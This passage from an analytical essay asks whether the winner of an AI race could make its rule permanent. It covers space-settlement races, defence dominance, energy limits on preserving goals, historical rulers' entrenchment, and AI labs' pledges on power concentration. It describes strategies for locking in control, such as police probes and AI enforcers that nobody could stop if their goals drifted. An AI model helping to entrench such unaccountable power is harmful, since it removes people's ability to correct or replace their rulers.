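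Suppose the next star is ten light years away and seeds travel at half the speed of light. Settlers who wait 100 years before launching might send enough seeds for 1,000 to survive, but they advance at only 8% of the speed of light. Those who wait 20 years might get only one survivor each time, but they advance at 25% and reach every new star first. If they usually had two survivors, others could launch sooner and overtake them. Competition therefore shortens the wait until the average settlement on the frontier has just one surviving seed.

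Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Under these conditions, a constitution that slowed its followers would rarely reach the frontier.

But loyal settlers could also race first and carry out their constitution later. Storing their goal would add almost no weight, and the reachable universe is finite, so a tiny disadvantage in speed can't add up forever. Settlers who were slower by one part in a million would be only 10,000 light years behind after a journey of ten billion. Their makers would need to instruct them to stop racing once there was nothing left to claim, but they could build that in.

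Armstrong and Sandberg add that their plan leaves little time for selection, since at most two steps would separate the original culture from its most distant colonies. Crossing the Milky Way in hops of ten light years would take 10,000 generations. If each generation had a 0.01% chance of changing its goal, a lineage would have a 63% chance of changing at least once over 10,000 generations and a 0.02% chance over two. If a first wave with stable values claimed every star and could defend them all, later waves would have no stars left to take.

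But competition might make the winner use more steps. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources travels directly to a destination 200 light years away in 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years to go directly, but only 214 if it first gathered resources from nearby stars. The richer group could prevent this by claiming those stars too. Sandberg finds that if both groups start at the same time and know each other's plans, the richer one can win everywhere.

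In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A winner that controlled every launch would be an extreme case of coordination. His wildfire scenario is therefore a better prediction for a world with no winner, or one whose winner let other groups leave.

Stopping everyone from leaving could be difficult, since a few fast probes might be enough for an escape. *Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) argues that competing groups would most likely either flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or expand in all directions to claim as much as possible. Over a billion light years, police travelling one part in a billion faster could catch fugitives who had left about a year earlier. But the police would need to know where the fugitives had gone, and dust might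 limit both groups to the same top speed. Some fugitives could also settle farther away than the police could ever reach.

Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that a dominant group could best prevent escape by getting everywhere first. It could send "police probes" to most of the reachable universe, even if it had no other use for the galaxies there.

### Who defence would protect

Whether the winner could keep all these stars depends on how hard they are to attack. Defence dominance means that, with the available technology, holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. Forethought argues that if star systems had this advantage, their first owner could keep them indefinitely, whether it got them by arriving first or by buying them at auction.

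But a settlement that rebelled against the winner would have the same protection. Suppose attackers need 100 times the defenders' resources. A million loyal settlements could defeat one rebel if enough were close by. Once rebels held about 1% of all resources, though, the loyal settlements couldn't defeat them even together. Defence dominance would therefore help the winner most if every settlement were loyal by the time it could defend itself.

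Sandberg assumes that nobody would invade a claimed system, because its owners could destroy its resources rather than surrender them, and the invader would have spent its own for nothing. He makes an exception for invaders who want something other than resources, and a regime trying to eliminate rebels might be one. If the rebels destroyed their own resources, they would help the regime eliminate them.

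Destroying a settlement may also be much easier than capturing it, because a weapon doesn't have to slow down when it arrives. One of the five-kilogram probes above, travelling at 99% of the speed of light, would hit with the energy of about 650 million tonnes of TNT. If it came from ten light years away, the light from its launch would reach the settlement only 37 days before the probe. The defenders could spread out among thousands of small habitats so that no single hit would kill them all, but we don't know which side would have the advantage once both had reached the limits of technology.

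In *Nautilus*, the philosopher Émile Torres draws on evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this Hobbesian picture of space largely flawed. A winner could reduce the danger by giving all its settlements the same goal, since they would have less to fight about. If some changed their goals anyway, strong defences would make war less attractive but also make the division between settlements permanent.

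### Aliens and the end of usable energy

Even if the winner controlled every settlement from Earth, it could still meet an alien civilisation outside its control. In 2021, Robin Hanson and three colleagues modelled "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the regions they occupy. The researchers started from the puzzle of why humans seem to have appeared so early in the universe's history, when many stars will last for trillions of years. If grabby civilisations soon fill the universe, new civilisations like ours can appear only early, before all the space is taken.

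They estimate that our descendants could meet such aliens in roughly 200 million to two billion years, and that each grabby civilisation will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the upper figure is less than 1% of the galaxies in the antimatter plan above. These estimates depend heavily on guesses about how often advanced life appears, and on the assumption that its rarity explains our early arrival.

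Finnveden and colleagues think we probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years, even if aliens are fairly common. They therefore don't expect aliens to disturb a regime in its first few million years. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates a chance of around 50% that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if all life on Earth died out.

If neither side could take occupied territory, a meeting with aliens might only settle the border between the two. If attack were easier, Finnveden and colleagues say, the outcome would be hard to predict. The aliens might have been expanding for a billion years longer, and the winner's lead over other humans would not help against them.

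This danger might eventually pass. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have made it impossible to travel beyond a group of a few dozen nearby galaxies. If one regime controls such a group by then, nobody outside the group will be able to interfere with it again.

The regime will still run out of usable energy. The smallest stars can shine for trillions of years, and after that it will have to rely on stored energy. Even keeping its goal intact takes energy, because correcting a faulty bit means erasing the error. Erasing a bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. At the present temperature of deep space, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, one joule is enough for at most 4 × 10²² corrections.

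The universe will get colder as it expands, so the same energy could correct more errors later. Sandberg cites his earlier finding that using up resources too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰. The physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel, writing with Hanson, replied in 2019 that a civilisation gains nothing by waiting, because it can use colder or more orderly parts of its surroundings to erase errors as efficiently now as it could later. Either way, a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of corrections. Once the energy runs out, nobody can repair the copies of the winner's goal, and they will slowly fill with errors.

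## Whether a winner would choose to make its rule permanent

A winner with loyal AI, no rivals and nothing to stop it expanding into space could still hold free elections after ten years. As long as it might realistically do that, its rule isn't permanent, however secure it is.

Suppose the head of the winning lab is a cautious woman who doesn't want to be a dictator. She takes control because she fears someone else will build a second superintelligence and misuse it, and she promises a world election in ten years. When the ten years are up, she asks for ten more. If she has an independent 20% chance of stepping down at the end of each decade, the chance that she will still be in charge after a century is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). But if each extension makes her more reluctant to leave, she may never leave.

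### Reasons to stay

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that people who care about anything in the future can protect it better if they stay in power. They also have to worry about who might replace them. A liberal who fears a fascist takeover and a fascist who fears communism might each think it reckless to leave. After ten years or a thousand, a cautious ruler could honestly say that voters might elect a fanatic who would never hold another election.

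Fear of a rival's victory already influences the race. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns of a global totalitarian dictatorship and considers the Chinese Communist Party the most serious threat. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to become strong enough in AI to contain autocracies. He also wants strict limits on what democracies do with AI at home, and he doesn't propose permanent rule. But an alliance with that aim would have a reason to keep its lead for as long as an autocracy could reappear.

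A ruler who expected to live for thousands of years would have more to lose by giving up power, and her AI advisers could explain exactly how to keep it.

Economic growth might also make stability easier for the winner to afford. Spending half of today's world output on guards and surveillance would make most people much poorer. But if output first doubled ten times, the government could spend half of it and still leave about 500 times what the world produces now. Finnveden and colleagues expect such spending to appeal to people who care less about each extra dollar as they get richer. People who always want more resources, and care as much about the distant future as about today, would also have reason to spend on stability, because most resources are in space and they would want to be sure that settlers used those resources well for billions of years.

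Even a ruler who only wanted to be safe for one lifetime might build most of what permanent rule requires, because AI could greatly speed up wars and inventions. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that much of the effort comes at the beginning, such as reorganising the government so that it can constantly check its most important AI systems. Another thousand years might then take little more effort, though they accept that extra stability could also become harder to achieve. A ruler might, for example, set up worldwide surveillance to stop bioweapons and later find that it also protects her from being overthrown.

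If she steps down, someone else may take her place. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody makes a regime permanent. The chance that this happens is then 63% within 1,000 years and over 99.99% within 10,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues consider this kind of reasoning a solid argument that society will eventually stabilise some of its features. It doesn't show that the first winner would make her own rule permanent, but it does give her an excuse to stay, because leaving wouldn't be enough to stop someone else from doing so.

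### What past rulers did, and what kind of person wins

MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that some people would try to control the future once they could, because rulers have often tried to entrench themselves. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. Stalin's Great Terror killed about a million people, and the Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia.

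These examples show that the motive is common, but MacAskill chose them because the rulers tried to crush their opponents, so we can't learn from them how many other rulers had the chance and declined it. Most of the rulers in his examples wanted to win a conflict in their own lifetimes, a much smaller ambition than ruling for a million years.

MacAskill also argues that a global dictator would be unusually likely to have "dark tetrad" traits: sadism, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate people). If 5% of the contenders have these traits strongly, and each of them is ten times as likely to win as a contender without them, there is a 34% chance that the winner has them.

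The size of this effect depends on how people get to the top. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has said there is "a certain randomness" to who ends up leading the big AI companies, and that he is at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power they have gained. If luck plays a large part, the head of the winning lab may be fairly ordinary. A violent struggle for command inside the lab would favour more ruthless people.

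MacAskill uses this argument mainly to explain why a dictatorship might go very badly, for example because the dictator tortures his enemies for fun. It is weaker evidence about how long the dictatorship would last. A narcissist might not care what happens after his death, while a kind ruler who is sure she knows best might try hard to preserve her regime forever.

### Reasons to stop

Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody might be willing to build an extremely stable institution whose goal they couldn't later change. The cautious ruler might be wrong about what is best, and waiting could give her time to find out. Suppose she is 70% confident that her draft constitution is the right one, and ten more years of study would raise this to 90%. Suppose also that she has a 5% chance of losing power in the meantime, and would then get the wrong constitution. She should wait before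 making anything permanent, because waiting gives her about an 86% chance of getting the right constitution (0.95 × 0.9), compared with 70% if she acts now.

A winner who delayed permanent decisions would still hold power while she waited. Doubts about her own values give her a reason to avoid such decisions, but also a reason to stay in charge until the doubts are gone. Wanting to keep her options open also gives her a reason to stay, because the easiest way to keep every option is to keep all the power. These arguments favour stepping down only if she also cares about other people's options, or thinks that they would find her mistakes sooner than she would.

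She might also gain from bargaining. MacAskill points out that any dictatorship loses the benefits of trade between people with different moral views. Suppose she mainly wants to protect wildlife on Earth, while an evenly matched rival mainly wants to build civilisations around other stars. If they fight for everything, each has a 50% chance of getting what they want, but both can get nearly all of it by agreeing that she gets the Earth and he gets the stars.

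Rivals have a very good reason to make a deal before anyone has won, because the winner would control both the Earth and the stars, and the loser would have much less to offer. A deal made earlier would still bind the winner if both sides had built AI systems to enforce it. Neither side would then rule alone, but the treaty might be permanent.

Some leaders have given up power that they could probably have kept. George Washington resigned as commander of the American army in 1783 and left the presidency in 1797 after two terms. He was 65 when he left the presidency, so he was giving up only a few more years in power, while the cautious ruler might be giving up thousands. He could also retire without worrying that his successor would arrest him. The cautious ruler would need similar confidence in her safety, which she might not have if she had imprisoned many people during her ten years.

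The Roman general Sulla is a less comforting example. Roman dictators traditionally served for at most six months, but Sulla took the job in 82 BC with no time limit. He rewrote the constitution, partly to restrain ambitious politicians, and then resigned. Other politicians undid important parts of his reforms within about a decade, and Julius Caesar seized power in 49 BC. The cautious ruler might conclude that she can't safely leave until nobody else can take power the way she did.

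### Control "only at first"

In 2017, Elon Musk proposed to control OpenAI only at first, but the details of his plan gave his co-founders good reason to doubt that his control would end. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, he suggested that he and his fellow investors appoint four directors while the other founders held three seats. The board would then grow to about 16, reducing his influence to 25%. But all but one of the existing directors would have to approve each new one, so any two of those four directors could have blocked the growth that was supposed to end his control.

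Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Sam Altman testified that Musk refused to sign a contract limiting his control to the early days. When the other founders asked what would happen if he died, Musk reportedly said maybe he should pass control to his children. Altman was testifying against Musk in a bitter lawsuit, so he had a reason to make Musk look bad. Even so, before the cautious ruler's ten years begin, her deputies should ask her whether she will sign a contract limiting her control to that period and what would happen if she died.

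Short extensions could also help people avoid a bad permanent decision. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, imagines that the country leading in AI calls a one-month convention with representatives from every country. They might agree on a constitution that lasts a year, then decide when it ends whether they need more time. He hopes that a little reflection would persuade people to reflect for longer. A commenter, Jacob Watts, replied that this could just as easily be a gradual slide into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year.

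Whether a renewal is dangerous depends heavily on who has to agree to it. If the cautious ruler stays unless someone removes her, she can stay in power by doing nothing. If her AI systems stop obeying her after ten years unless an independent assembly votes to renew her term, she has to persuade assembly members who might prefer someone else. The deadline would work only if she couldn't change it, so at least one rule would have to be fixed.

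### Fixing only a few rules

Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good to protect some institutions from every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. For example, a winner might make only two rules permanent, that nobody may seize power by force and that there must be free elections every four years. Voters could change everything else. The winner would hold power only until it lost an election, though the two rules might last for a million years.

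Germany's 1949 constitution already forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. The leaders of a successful coup could still ignore this ban, but AI systems that controlled every weapon could enforce it.

Making only some rules permanent, such as a ban on coups and a guarantee of free elections, could stop later rulers from locking in their own values. But it may require many of the same powers as full permanence. The enforcer has to control weapons and rival AI systems as closely as a dictator would to prevent a coup, and it has to decide which elections count as free.

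Someone could use this machinery to take full control in several ways. A person with the right keys could change the enforcer's goal. Or a government could persuade the enforcer that the main opposition party was planning a coup and had to be banned to protect democracy. Germany's constitution allows its highest court to ban parties that threaten democracy, and the court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. Whether or not those decisions were right, whoever has the power to protect elections can use it to decide who may take part in them.

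The list of fixed rules could also grow. MacAskill warns that a few minimal norms might lead to much more extensive lock-in. If each generation had a 10% chance of adding one permanent rule, there would be about four extra rules after 1,000 years and 4,000 after a million. Forbidding additions would prevent this, but then nobody could fix a danger that the founders had overlooked.

A winner could lower these risks by giving different systems responsibility for weapons, elections and interpretation, and by not letting the enforcer tax people or make ordinary laws. But the enforcer would still have to be stronger than everyone it might need to stop, so if its goals changed, nobody else could make it obey the two rules.

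### What labs and governments have promised

OpenAI's Charter, which Euronews (2026) dates to 2018, commits the company to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". In it, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI and to help it instead, typically once that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This could make a race safer, but it would also combine two leading projects and leave fewer rivals.

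Altman (2026) doesn't repeat that promise in *Our principles*, though he expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with other AGI projects. He writes that either a few companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI will resist the first outcome. He also wants democratic processes, not only AI labs, to settle the key decisions about AI. The Decoder notes that he doesn't present competition among many AI providers as an alternative, so OpenAI could give everyone access and remain at the centre. Altman repeated his worry about a handful of companies or people controlling AI in an August 2026 interview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

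Such statements are weak evidence about what a winner would do, because a company that secretly wanted to rule would probably publish the same principles. OpenAI also reserves the right to change its principles, although it promises to explain when and why. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post on an OpenAI blog that gives only his own views, Ball (2026) calls concentrated power the largest long-run risk from AI. He argues that written limits, which James Madison called "parchment barriers", aren't enough, and wants a balance of power in which no small group can dominate the rest.

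Amodei suggests that AI companies make more specific promises, such as not to stockpile military hardware or not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Outsiders could check these more easily than a promise to avoid "undue" concentration, because a company would struggle to explain away a warehouse full of armed drones.

Governments have often been more open about wanting to win. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, though he added that a monopoly would be undesirable and that Russia would share its knowledge. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration called for unchallenged American dominance in technology. However, wanting to dominate a technology is very different from wanting to rule everyone else forever.

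### How much this century might settle

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds, the variance is 2,500. If events this century then shift the chance of the good outcome to either 79% or 21%, the variance falls by about a third, to about 1,660.

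The variance would also fall by a third on average if this century had a one in three chance of settling everything and a two in three chance of settling nothing. We therefore can't infer from the estimate how likely any single event is to fix the future.

MacAskill's estimate also isn't the chance that someone will rule permanently, because the variance might fall without anyone ruling the world. Countries might divide up the stars among themselves, or parents might choose their children's values. His estimate is therefore compatible with 80,000 Hours' rough estimate of a less than 1% chance of stable totalitarianism over the next century. It is a personal judgement, not a calculation, and it doesn't indicate whether the future will be good. In the example, the variance falls by the same amount whether the chance of the good outcome rises to 79% or drops to 21%.
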